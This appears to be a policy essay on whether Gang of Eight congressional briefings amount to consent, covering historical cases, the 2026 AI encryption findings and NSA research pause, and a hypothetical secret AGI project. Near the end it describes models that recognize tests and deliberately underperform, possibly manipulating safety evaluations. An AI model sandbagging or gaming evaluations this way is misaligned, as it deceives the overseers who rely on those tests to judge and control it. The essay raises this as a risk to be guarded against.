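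The letter is decent evidence, though not proof, that one of the eight did not know how the review worked. It would be odd for Warner to ask what the standards were if officials had already told him. But politicians sometimes ask questions in public to get the answers on the record, and a classified briefing would not have helped the companies and customers the senators were worried about.

Senator Chuck Schumer, the minority leader and another of the eight, asked in September for a classified briefing for all senators. His request was close to the opposite of limited notification, and it suggests he did not think briefing only the eight was enough.

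Congress had received some information about AI in April, when companies gave classified briefings to House committee staff. Those briefings show that staff can hear sensitive information about AI, and that Congress does not have to rely on the president for all of it. But they took place before the executive order, the June withdrawal and the summer's encryption disclosures.

### The encryption findings

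Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much of the world's infrastructure. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for existing computers to solve. Cryptographers have long expected that a large quantum computer could solve some of them, so they designed a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, based on different mathematics. Most organizations thought they had years to switch.

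In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

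According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

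News reports based on unnamed sources describe the pause as a request, but Anthropic had lost two models to a government directive a few months earlier. The senators had asked in August about informal demands backed by the threat of export controls. There is no evidence that anyone threatened the companies over encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI had reported the problem themselves, so they may have been glad to cooperate. But an outsider would need to know what officials said to the companies to tell whether the pause was willing.

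On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices publicly warned in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat." A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a flaw can be serious before anyone can exploit it widely, but neither document explained this.

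Neither announcement named an affected algorithm. Three days later the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly and had since consulted closely with the government "on what to disclose and when."

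The companies also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Withholding the methods is easy to justify, but without the dates, nobody outside can calculate how long the government knew about the flaws before it warned the public. The official statement described the disclosures as recent, while VandeHei traced the conversations back to the summer.

### Whether the eight heard

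Neither the official statements nor VandeHei's account mentions anyone telling the eight about the encryption findings or the pause. This does not show that officials withheld the information from them. A briefing would almost certainly have been classified, so the public could not distinguish a leader who had been briefed and kept quiet from one who had not been briefed. Warner's letter does not settle the question, because he could not have mentioned classified findings in it even if he had known about them.

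The Gang of Eight statute probably did not require a briefing, because restricting American companies' research is not an attempt to influence conditions abroad. The NSA must keep the full intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it could argue that asking a company to stop research is not an intelligence activity.

The administration also had little practical need to involve Congress. In 1944 the War Department needed money from Congress for the atomic bomb, and a statute was an obstacle to the warrantless surveillance program. A pause costs the government almost nothing, and a company can agree to one without any change in the law. On the public record, the companies that found the flaws had the clearest say of any outsiders in when the public would learn about them.

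### The case for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy was the risk of theft. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The fear was realistic, since the Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers (Constantin, 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*).

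Repairs also take a long time. Organizations have to replace old encryption one system at a time, and some will need new hardware. Another of Trump's June orders gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the work, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. A foreign government that learned how to exploit the flaws before the repairs were finished could do enormous damage.

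Outsiders can infer part of a secret even from a vague warning. In guidance published alongside the December announcement, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the secret might be a way to break a widely used type, elliptic-curve cryptography, without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, though cryptographers use that word loosely. Soghoian (2026) collected these clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* within two days of the announcement. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

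Officials could reasonably have concluded from this that any announcement would set off a race between people repairing systems and people looking for the flaw. Waiting until they could give practical advice along with the bad news was a sensible plan.

But waiting was also risky. The NSA warned that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" so that they could decrypt it later. If they succeed, they will be able to read messages that people sent during the months of silence using encryption the government already had reason to doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the flaws, now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Banks and hospitals could not make the same choice until December.

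### The case for telling Congress

The arguments against a public announcement apply much less to a private briefing. Members of Congress needed to know roughly what the companies had found, how serious it was and what the administration was asking the companies to do, but not how to exploit the flaws. In December the three agencies published a version of the findings and their seriousness without naming an algorithm. A thief who wanted the methods would also do better to break into the companies' computers than to bug a senator's office, much as Soviet intelligence got its atomic secrets from the laboratories.

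Officials and companies had already shared the information somewhat more widely. On December 2, eight technology companies, including Cloudflare, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call to upgrade, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. Cloudflare had good reason to be told, because it has systems to repair, and the other companies may have endorsed the advice without knowing any details. But if a private company could be told about the problem, it is hard to see why the chairs of the intelligence committees could not.

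Congress could have used the information, because replacing the government's encryption costs money and Congress controls the budget. A few leaders who knew about the problem in August could have pushed for faster upgrades without explaining exactly why, as Speaker Sam Rayburn did with funding for the atomic bomb. That would have raised the same questions about what other members were voting for, though better encryption is much less controversial than a bomb.

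Soghoian, a privacy and cybersecurity expert, makes a different argument, about who should decide to keep a flaw secret. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so a flaw in common encryption helps its codebreaking but endangers the communications it protects. He raises the possibility that the agency already knew about these weaknesses and was exploiting them, though he has no evidence of this and points out that only people with access to classified information can say. If the agency did know, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive upgrade.

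The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies and the wider national security establishment to take part in these decisions. Elected leaders would be an obvious choice if they had technical advice. Jay Rockefeller felt unable to judge a surveillance program without it, and the security of elliptic curves is much harder to assess.

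### Was the pause a good idea?

Someone should also have asked whether the research pause was wise. Its supporters can argue that China cannot steal research the companies don't do. The companies seem to have had doubts about it. In their joint statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and add that American labs "are not the only research labs."

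One of the sources quoted by Geo News said that by early December the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a pause of a few months could use up most of the American lead in this kind of research. The pause might still be worthwhile if it prevented a theft. Reasonable people who know all the facts could disagree about this, so it is a poor question for one agency to settle in private.

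The NSA is now considering much broader restrictions. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking results first. Commercial users would also find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. Soghoian expects this attempt to fail too, because foreign companies would do the research instead. Some of the many foreign cryptographers at American companies could also lose access to their own work.

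In a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that deciding "who sees what when" was properly up to the government. That is a good argument against letting OpenAI decide alone, but it leaves open whether Congress or another part of the government should decide.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. If they become binding, the administration will have to identify a law that allows them, and Congress will have an obvious occasion to ask what happened over the summer. The administration may never need to ask Congress for anything if the proposals remain requests that companies think it wise to accept.

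## What the cases have in common, where they differ and which repairs have been proposed

Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the eight heard about the encryption findings. The older cases are better documented, and most of them fall short of delegated consent in similar ways. The table compares the cases with the six conditions for delegated consent.

| Case | Authority to agree | Material facts | Means to judge | Power to refuse | Recorded agreement | Answerability |
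|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb budget, 1944–45 | Partly met | Met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Iran arms sales, 1985–86 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| NSA surveillance, 2001–07 | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| CIA interrogations, 2002–09 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
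| Iraqi election plan, 2004 | Not met | Partly met | Unknown | Partly met | Unknown | Partly met |
| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | Not met | Unknown | Met |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Venezuela raid, January 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Start of the Iran war, February 2026 | Not met | Partly met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Met |
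| AI models and encryption, 2026 | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these marks are debatable. The leaders briefed in 1944 had the material facts about the money they were asked for, but not about how the government would use the bomb. The Iraqi election plan gets "partly met" for the power to refuse because Nancy Pelosi's objection seems to have worked, even though President George W. Bush was free to ignore it. In the Iran arms sales and the Venezuela raid, the eight heard nothing beforehand, so they made no decision that anyone could hold them to.

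### Why the conditions fail

Congress never gave the Gang of Eight the authority to agree or the power to refuse. The members briefed on the atomic bomb had more of both because the War Department needed an appropriation from Congress.

The cases in the table score best on answerability, but little of that is due to the law. Voters learned about the surveillance program from a newspaper and about the bin Laden raid from the president. The statute does not require anyone to tell the public what the eight heard, even decades later.

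The executive branch is mostly responsible for the missing facts and missing advice. Drawing on her experience as a CIA lawyer and then as general counsel of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Vicki Divoll writes in *The "Full Access Doctrine"* (2011) that even the most tightly held programs rarely involve fewer than a hundred executive branch officials. Ten or more government lawyers commonly review the most controversial programs, while the intelligence committees often get no lawyer. In 2010 the House intelligence committee finished investigating 16 cases, across three administrations, in which agencies had not given Congress complete, timely and accurate information.

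The briefings also make it hard for leaders to deliberate together. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials sometimes brief them by secure phone, and often one at a time. The Service could not determine whether the eight had ever asked to meet as a group.

Members of Congress share the blame because they left powers unused. The intelligence committees never wrote the procedures that the sponsors of the 1980 act expected. According to Heidi Kitrosser's *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008), neither committee had yet used its process for making a secret public.

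Congress has also been lax about enforcing its written demands. Divoll describes a Senate committee review of 84 reports that intelligence agencies owed Congress between December 2001 and May 2002. Seven arrived complete and on time, and 51 never arrived. Congress responded by dropping some outdated requirements and giving the agencies an automatic 30-day extension on the rest. This response gave agencies little reason to fear consequences for an oral briefing that lacked detail.

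### Short operations, long programs and doubtful laws

Limited notification works best for an operation that is brief and clearly lawful, because the leaders have one plan to understand, the need for secrecy soon ends, and the president isn't asking them to make up for legal authority he lacks. Their agreement may still not amount to democratic consent, but the public can soon judge both the operation and the leaders who kept quiet about it.

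Programs that run for years are much harder to agree to. The surveillance program changed in 2004, the CIA kept adding prisoners, and elections and committee changes replaced the leaders who had attended the early briefings. A leader who agreed in the first year has not agreed to what the program became by the fourth, and a successor who first hears about it then may feel it is too late to object.

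Doubtful legality makes things worse because the most important fact is then a legal one, and the leaders have no lawyer. Balkinization (2008) summarizes a 2008 account in which Jane Harman, for example, said officials had assured her that the surveillance program complied with the law. When the press exposed the program, she called a former CIA general counsel, and that call gave her "the first inkling" that it did not comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Her account is a little hard to reconcile with the March 2004 meeting, where she heard that the acting attorney general would not certify the program.

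Presidents also have the most reason to limit notification when a program is risky or legally weak, since Congress is most likely to oppose those programs. Divoll concludes that the activities most in need of oversight get the least. The cases mostly support her, though they may be unrepresentative because harmless secrets rarely become public controversies.

### Why both sides put up with it

Even a bad briefing is useful to a president, because officials can say that Congress knew if the program later becomes a scandal. Kathleen Clark (2010), in *A New Era of Openness?*, writes that Gang of Eight notification "inoculates the executive branch from later political backlash," because officials can treat Congress's inaction as an endorsement. Divoll says much the same of the Gang of Four and calls its members potential scapegoats.

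Officials did use this defense. After the surveillance program became public, White House counselor Dan Bartlett said, according to Kitrosser, that leaders who thought it illegal would have been "screaming from the mountaintops," but he did not mention that officials had told those leaders to keep quiet.

Briefed members have their own reasons to accept the arrangement. Kitrosser points out that hard work on secret oversight wins no votes because nobody sees it. A member who pushes for more disclosure also risks being accused, effectively, of helping the enemy. She cites a January 2002 poll in which more than 90 percent of respondents wanted to keep or strengthen laws giving the public access to environmental information, but 67 percent agreed with removing such information to protect homeland security.

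The lack of a record also protects members. A leader who said nothing can later claim to have had concerns, or never to have heard about the worst part. She may well be telling the truth, but nobody can check. A leader who did object can't prove it unless she wrote a letter, as Jay Rockefeller did. Both sides therefore have a reason to avoid good records, which helps explain why decades of complaints about note-taking have changed so little.

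### Is a weak check better than none?

Defenders of the briefings reply, as Birch Bayh did in 1980, that informing eight leaders is better than informing none. Rockefeller had more reason than most to dislike the procedure, but he still wanted to keep it. In 2009 he and Senator Olympia Snowe, a Republican, wrote that many members believed it "can serve an important purpose" when an extraordinarily sensitive covert action calls for quick notice.

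There is good evidence for this reply. Nobody in Congress could question the Iran arms sales, but Pelosi could at least telephone the White House about the Iraqi election. Kitrosser, who favors stricter rules, worries that some presidents would tell nobody if they couldn't limit a briefing to a few members.

Clark thinks the procedure provides only the appearance of a check. That seems too strong given the Iraqi case, but she is right about the danger. A weak check can be worse than none if it persuades judges, officials or voters that Congress has approved something it hasn't. When the White House asked Michael Hayden in 2004 to continue surveillance without the Justice Department's approval, he went ahead partly because of the leaders' supposed support. The reply succeeds as a defense of giving notice, but it doesn't help a president who wants to count that notice as consent.

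### Letting Congress set the limits

The most serious attempt at reform came in 2009, when Pelosi and the CIA were disputing what she had heard about waterboarding. The House intelligence committee voted to delete the Gang of Eight clause. Its amendment would have required the president to brief every member of both intelligence committees unless a committee decided, under its own written procedures, that some members did not need to know.

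The bill also included several less famous provisions:

- The president would have to disclose the legal basis of intelligence activities, including dissenting legal views.
- Any member told about a covert action could send an objection to the director of national intelligence, who would have to pass it to the president within 48 hours.
- The CIA's inspector general would audit every covert action at least once every three years.

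On July 8 the White House said that President Barack Obama's senior advisers would recommend a veto. It said the amendment would undermine a "fundamental compact" between Congress and the president. Clark found that Bush's administration had used the same phrase the year before against a bill that withheld 75 percent of the main intelligence budget until the full committees had heard about covert actions. The phrase is misleading because this compact is a statute, which Congress can amend.

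Obama's advisers also threatened a veto over the provision on legal views, which they said would intrude on confidential legal advice. That objection is more reasonable, since lawyers who expect Congress to read their doubts may stop writing them down. But in March 2004 the eight lacked the kind of dissenting legal views that this provision covers.

Republicans on the committee objected instead that the amendment did not require the two parties to agree on who should be told and had no way of settling a dispute with the president. They predicted a constitutional deadlock over the most sensitive secrets.

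Judged by the six conditions, the House bill would have improved the briefings in several ways. A few members chosen by a committee to hear a secret on its behalf would have had some authority from their colleagues, though only to listen. The provision on legal views would have given them better facts, and a formal objection would have made it hard for officials to claim that nobody objected. The bill would not have let anyone stop an operation.

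The House eventually accepted the Senate's milder version, which became law in 2010. Third Way's *Putting Intelligence Oversight on Stronger Footing* had urged Obama to at least tell the other committee members when a Gang of Eight briefing took place. The new law did that, but those members still can't hear the secret itself.

A rejected amendment to the House bill would have let each committee's chair and senior minority member turn down a president's request to limit access, but only if both agreed. If they disagreed, the president's limits would have applied.

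This answers the Republicans' complaint about deadlock, and it would have given two leaders a clear right to share what they knew. Its weakness is the tiebreaker, because one of the two normally belongs to the president's party, so the president would need only one ally to keep the secret from everyone else. It would still be better than a system in which the president needs nobody's agreement.

### Lawyers, records and expiry dates

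Letting leaders consult staff is probably the easiest repair. Committee staff need security clearances to see classified information, while members do not. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*, Clark reviews past disclosures by Congress and finds that members have endangered secrecy more than staff have. She wants the committees to adopt rules confirming that their leaders may share restricted briefings with cleared staff when oversight requires it. Point of Order's *Kathleen Clark on the "Right to Counsel" in Intelligence Oversight* (2011) broadly endorses the idea.

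Each chamber writes its own rules, so the committees could do this without the president's signature. Officials might respond by telling the leaders less. Kitrosser's version tries to address this risk by having staff normally attend but letting the executive branch object and negotiate terms with the members involved, as long as both sides put their reasons in writing. Advisers would give leaders much of what they need to make a judgment, but would not guarantee that officials told them the truth.

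Kitrosser also proposes that members acknowledge each notification in writing and, if they wish, record their response. The documents would become public after five to ten years unless the government could justify keeping them secret.

A signed form would have settled much of the argument over the interrogation briefings. But a member who fears blame could sign for the briefing and leave the rest blank, which would prove only that the member had been briefed. To record consent, leaders would have to mark on the form whether they agree, object or do not know enough to decide. Officials and leaders would also need to sign the same description of the program, so that neither could later dispute what was said. Ten years is a long time to wait for the form, since half of the eight leaders from 2004 had left Congress within five years.

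An expiry date for limited notification would help most with long programs. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2009 that the limit could last only while an operation remained sensitive, and that the eight, rather than the president, could decide when to tell the full committees. The law has required a 180-day review since 2010, but Divoll objects that the president renews the secrecy by applying the same vague test that justified it.

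She is right that a deadline means little if the same person can extend it. Bush's surveillance order expired about every 45 days, and he kept renewing it. An effective deadline would automatically disclose the secret to the full committees unless someone other than the president voted to extend the secrecy. That would make the eight answerable to their colleagues while a program was still running, but a raid that lasts one night would be over before the deadline.

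Even with all these repairs, the eight still could not refuse a program. A binding veto would probably be unconstitutional after *INS v. Chadha*, so the power to refuse would have to come from a president's promise or from a program's need for new money or new law.

### Opening the secrets to more of Congress

Divoll would rather replace the Gang of Eight than repair it. She argues that the Constitution entitles Congress to almost anything the executive branch knows, apart from the president's private deliberations, because Congress needs information to legislate, spend money and investigate. She accepts that Congress does not need to see all intelligence, but she argues that Congress should decide who sees what, and that a president should never be able to satisfy the law by telling so few members that Congress cannot act.

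Clark also objects that eight people cannot pass a law. Kitrosser defends Congress's right to set the rules but is more cautious about what they should be. She points out that a president's ability to keep secrets is different from a right to keep them from Congress, and that the Constitution mentions secrecy only when it lets each chamber withhold parts of its own journal. She is willing to abolish the Gang of Eight option if Congress could win the public argument. Otherwise, she would keep it, clarify when it applies and make sure the full committees are eventually informed.

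Kitrosser's approach seems more practical, because presidents of both parties reject Divoll's principle and courts rarely settle such disputes. *Turf Wars* (Block, 2020) proposes turning the Gang of Eight into a permanent joint committee that could issue subpoenas and sue a president who withheld intelligence programs from the regular committees. This would help leaders get the facts, but lawsuits are slow and an operation may start the next day. *The Era of Asking Is Over* (Cash) revisits Divoll's doctrine and urges Congress to use the powers it already has instead of asking for access. This is sensible advice, but the members who most need to follow it often don't know there is anything to ask about.

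The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that legislators who oversee secret programs have to do much of that work in secret. Citizens therefore cannot tell whether their overseers are asking hard questions, protecting their own party or going along with the president. Giving more legislators access does not solve this problem. Sagar thinks democracies end up relying on officials who leak to the press, though he also worries about leakers' motives.

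The interrogation program is some evidence for his view. In 2005 Rockefeller asked for a full investigation, and his own committee declined to approve one. A government legal opinion on interrogation had leaked to the press the year before, but most details of the program were still secret, so voters had little basis for judging the committee's decision.

But the same committee, with its full membership and staff, later investigated the program in depth and published much of what it found, which eight leaders without notes could not have done. The investigation came only after Bush had acknowledged the program, which is Sagar's point, so wider access would probably work best alongside something like Kitrosser's disclosure dates. Members have a much better reason to ask hard questions if they know that voters will read the file while they are still in office.

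## Whether eight leaders could consent to a secret program to build transformative AI

A president could probably start building transformative AI in secret without telling the Gang of Eight. Such AI would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but the law on briefing the eight covers only attempts to influence conditions abroad. Training a model in Tennessee wouldn't count as such an attempt, even if the purpose is to stay ahead of China.

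AI research could still come under the covert action law indirectly. If a president has already approved a covert action, such as disrupting another country's AI program, the duty to report significant new undertakings could extend to related research. Under the U.S. Code, one factor the president must weigh is whether an undertaking needs wider authority for "research, development, or operations." The eight leaders might therefore be told about a project that grew out of a covert action, but they would not be told about a standalone project.

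### Which reporting laws would apply

Other laws would probably require officials to tell someone in Congress. The general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed might not be enough, because officials could argue that building a general-purpose AI system is research rather than an intelligence activity.

More specific rules cover special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than their classification level requires. Who is told about a program depends on who runs it.

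| Who runs the project | Who must get notice before it starts | How officials can limit the details |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | The armed services and appropriations committees, at least 30 days ahead | Give sensitive details only to the panels' chairs and senior minority members |
| Intelligence agency | The intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders | No waiver |
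| Energy Department's nuclear security agency | The armed services and appropriations committees, at least 30 days ahead | Waive the notice and the wait, and tell only the chairs and senior minority members |
| Another civilian department | The four party leaders and several committees, at least 30 days ahead | A waiver exists, but the same people still get the details |
| White House or any other federal body | The four party leaders, at least 30 days ahead | No waiver |
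| Private company working alone | Nobody | Not applicable |

The Defense Department's waiver creates the best-known small group. Under the U.S. Code, the sensitive details of a waived program go to the chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee, each appropriations committee and each appropriations subcommittee on defense. That is at most twelve people, none of whom has to be in the Gang of Eight. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2012 Air Force instruction that lets other members of the defense committees see all the department's special access programs except the waived ones.

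In 2021 Congress barred the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting those committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. But the same section of the U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, has its own waiver, so it is unclear how much the prohibition changes.

Intelligence agencies have less freedom to limit notice. *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars an agency from creating a controlled access program, the intelligence equivalent of a special access program, before it notifies the committees and party leaders. The director of national intelligence must then brief them at least twice a year.

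The weakest protection may apply where an AI project is most likely to end up. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which is about a national project to build AI much more capable than people. They concluded that if one department oversaw the project, that department would probably have to be Energy. Under the U.S. Code, the department's nuclear security agency can skip the usual notice and 30-day wait if its administrator decides that complying would harm national security. The Code's stricter civilian rules would apply elsewhere in the department.

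Briefing the eight would satisfy the notice rule only for a project run by the White House or another body that the other laws do not cover. Congress closed that gap in 2022 with the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which covers even secret programs the president orders personally. The four party leaders must get a briefing before anyone spends money, and an annual report on costs. This gives them more warning than the covert action law guarantees, but no power to stop the program.

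The military cyber laws in the U.S. Code mostly apply once the military uses a system or adopts a plan. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation, and a neighboring section requires quarterly briefings to the committees on cyber operations. *Military information support operations in information environment* sets a 48-hour deadline for reporting new plans for influence campaigns. The exception is a quarterly summary of legal reviews of cyber weapons. A project could train and test an AI system for years without triggering the other duties.

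None of these laws covers a private company's internal research, so a company that automated AI research with its own money would not have to notify Congress. A government contract could bring some of that research under these laws, because agencies must report intelligence activities that others carry out on their behalf. When companies warned the executive branch about encryption in 2026, these laws did not require them to tell Congress too.

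### One briefing and five decisions

Suppose a president secretly orders the nuclear security agency to build AI that can do AI research without human help. Two AI companies supply models and engineers. In an hour-long briefing, the president explains the aim and the main risks to the eight leaders and asks whether they agree. All eight say yes, and an aide writes it down.

This briefing is better than almost any on record, and the leaders' agreement to *start* the project would be meaningful because they knew its purpose and little would be lost by stopping a month later. But their agreement would not replace the legal duty to inform the leaders of the defense committees, and it would cover only the research they had heard about.

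Funding the project is a separate decision that belongs to Congress as a whole. Harris and Harris expected a national project to cost significantly more per year than the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and they doubted that the government could pay for all of it. Under their plan, private investors would keep paying to make the AI more capable, while the government paid for security, oversight and research on controlling it.

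That division would weaken Congress's power to refuse. If members voted against the money, they would cut the parts that make the project safer, while investors could keep paying for the rest. A leader who had agreed to start the project would then face great pressure to fund it, even if she had changed her mind.

Eight months later, the project's researchers warn that the newest model seems to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities when it can tell it is being tested. The director thinks some extra training has fixed this. Continuing the project now requires new agreement from the leaders, because they said yes before anyone had evidence that the model might be hiding what it can do, and that evidence could change a reasonable person's answer. If this were a covert action, the president would have to report any significant change to it. The laws on special access programs require notice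 of new programs and changes in classification, but have no equivalent rule for a safety warning.

The next decision is whether to deploy the model inside the project, where it would run experiments and write its successor's code. Agreeing to build a model does not imply agreeing to use it this way. The leaders could have agreed in advance to deployment if the model passed certain tests. That would be reasonable if the tests were reliable, but the warning is a reason to doubt that they are.

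Finally, officials propose *using* the model to sabotage a Chinese data center. If the government intends to hide its role, this is probably a covert action. The eight might then get their first briefing under the covert action law, after the decisions that made the operation possible. If the military carried out the sabotage openly or as an ordinary secret cyber operation, the defense committees might not hear about it until two days afterward.

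A leader's agreement to one step is therefore weak evidence of agreement to the next. A defender of the project could fairly reply that nobody spends hundreds of billions of dollars on a system without expecting to use it, and the leaders who funded the atomic bomb must have expected the same. But a leader can expect a system to be used without having agreed to how it will be used, against whom, or after what warnings.

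Each step also makes it harder for the eight to refuse the next one. By the time they hear about the safety warning, the government has built the data centers and China may have responded. So the president has more reason to ask them again at each stage, even though they are less free to say no.

### How AI differs from earlier secrets

A secret AI program differs most clearly from covert action in its effects at home. Arming a faction abroad does not directly change most Americans' lives, but AI that could replace most workers would. Harris and Harris also worry that a political appointee who oversaw the project might end up with more power than any leader in history. This is a strong reason to want wider agreement before deployment, but a weaker reason to want it before research begins, because a model that nobody has used or stolen affects few people.

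Some of the effects may also be irreversible. Voters can punish leaders who approved a disastrous raid, and a new president can stop similar ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. If that happened, publishing the leaders' decision five years later would be too late for voters to act on it. Skeptics may doubt that losing control is likely, and irreversibility alone does not distinguish AI from the atomic bomb, whose invention was also permanent. But even a modest chance of a permanent mistake is a good reason to get broader agreement beforehand.

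The covert action law's 180-day review is far too slow for a project that can change in weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a speculative scenario in which AI improves itself to a radically superhuman level within hours or minutes. Nobody could consult Congress during such an event, so any agreement would have to set limits in advance. In less extreme cases, the speed of AI development is an argument for consulting small groups that can meet often.

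A project this large would also be hard to hide, which weakens the case for keeping its existence from Congress. Everyone Harris and Harris spoke to agreed that it would use too much energy to conceal from foreign rivals. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the work across distant sites would leave the links between those sites too exposed. If China knows about the project and most members of Congress don't, secrecy mainly keeps it from Americans. The government might still disguise the project's purpose by working inside an ordinary commercial data center, and it would have good reason to hide technical details and how close the project was to success.

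Leaders would also struggle to judge what they heard. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes a limit of two cleared staff per House member and, in most cases, per senator. A House member's personal staff cannot have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers much of the most sensitive intelligence. Committee staff come under separate rules, so the four committee leaders can probably get better help than many of their colleagues. But few lawyers or intelligence experts could tell whether a model had really stopped cheating on its tests.

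The most unusual problem is that even honest officials could give the eight leaders a false picture of the program, because they might not know the facts themselves. The officials who briefed Congress on surveillance ran that program, but most of the engineers on an AI project would work for companies. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people, in government and at the labs, that some companies filter what officials learn. These companies' policy teams pass on selected information, and researchers who want to talk to the government may not be allowed to.

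The engineers in turn depend on evaluations, and a capable model might manipulate the results. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can recognize tests and deliberately underperform on them. If the eight leaders could question researchers directly, they would no longer depend on secondhand accounts. This would reduce the risk of being misled by the evaluations but not eliminate it, because researchers can be wrong about their own models.

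### The case for telling only eight

The risk of theft is a serious reason to restrict these briefings anyway. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, could copy years of work almost at once. Harris and Harris report that researchers at one American company joked that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything.

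The joke is about a company, though, not Congress. Members would not need the weights or the training methods, so a leak from a briefing would do much less damage than a theft from the project. The project's timetable is more sensitive. If China learned that the United States was three months from a decisive breakthrough, it might try to sabotage the data centers or rush its own project. Harris and Harris also argue that a longer lead would give Americans more time to learn how to control the system. Telling a few leaders the timetable would be less risky than telling hundreds of members.

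The best version of restricted briefing would treat the leaders' agreement as provisional. The eight might approve research for 60 days, up to an agreed level of capability. Their approval would end sooner if the project reached that level or a serious safety warning arrived. To go further, the president would need to ask again and eventually put the question to the full committees or to Congress.

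The leaders' agreement would keep up with fast progress much better if it lapsed when AI capability grew by a set amount, not just after 180 days. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that AI companies already scheduled safety tests this way in 2025, based on growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods. OpenAI tested again whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic when it had grown fourfold, and Google DeepMind when it had grown sixfold.

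Asking the eight leaders to approve each step would be far closer to consent than briefing them once at the start. They could agree to a limited step based on current facts and later refuse the next one. This would also satisfy much of the need for secrecy and speed, because eight people can meet within hours.

It is hard to make the lapse binding. If the president can continue the project after the leaders' approval ends, the new meeting is only consultation. A binding veto for the eight would probably be unconstitutional, but Congress could fund the project for short periods and require a new vote to continue. Harris and Harris instead prefer funding that remains available from year to year, because they fear that budget fights would freeze the project. They acknowledge that this would reduce Congress's power.

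A race would also pressure leaders to keep renewing approval. Few politicians would want to let it lapse if officials said that China was only weeks behind. The eight would therefore especially need independent advice on how close China is, since the people running a project have a reason to make the race look tight.

### A 72-hour rule for autonomous cyber weapons

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for notifying legislatures. The plan covers cyber weapons that can start an operation without a person approving each attack. A government that authorized one for offensive use that could affect civilian infrastructure would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours. Purely defensive systems would be exempt.

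The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the system and who was in command, and that someone had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects but omit the underlying classified evidence. The oversight body could then question the technical reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted summary.

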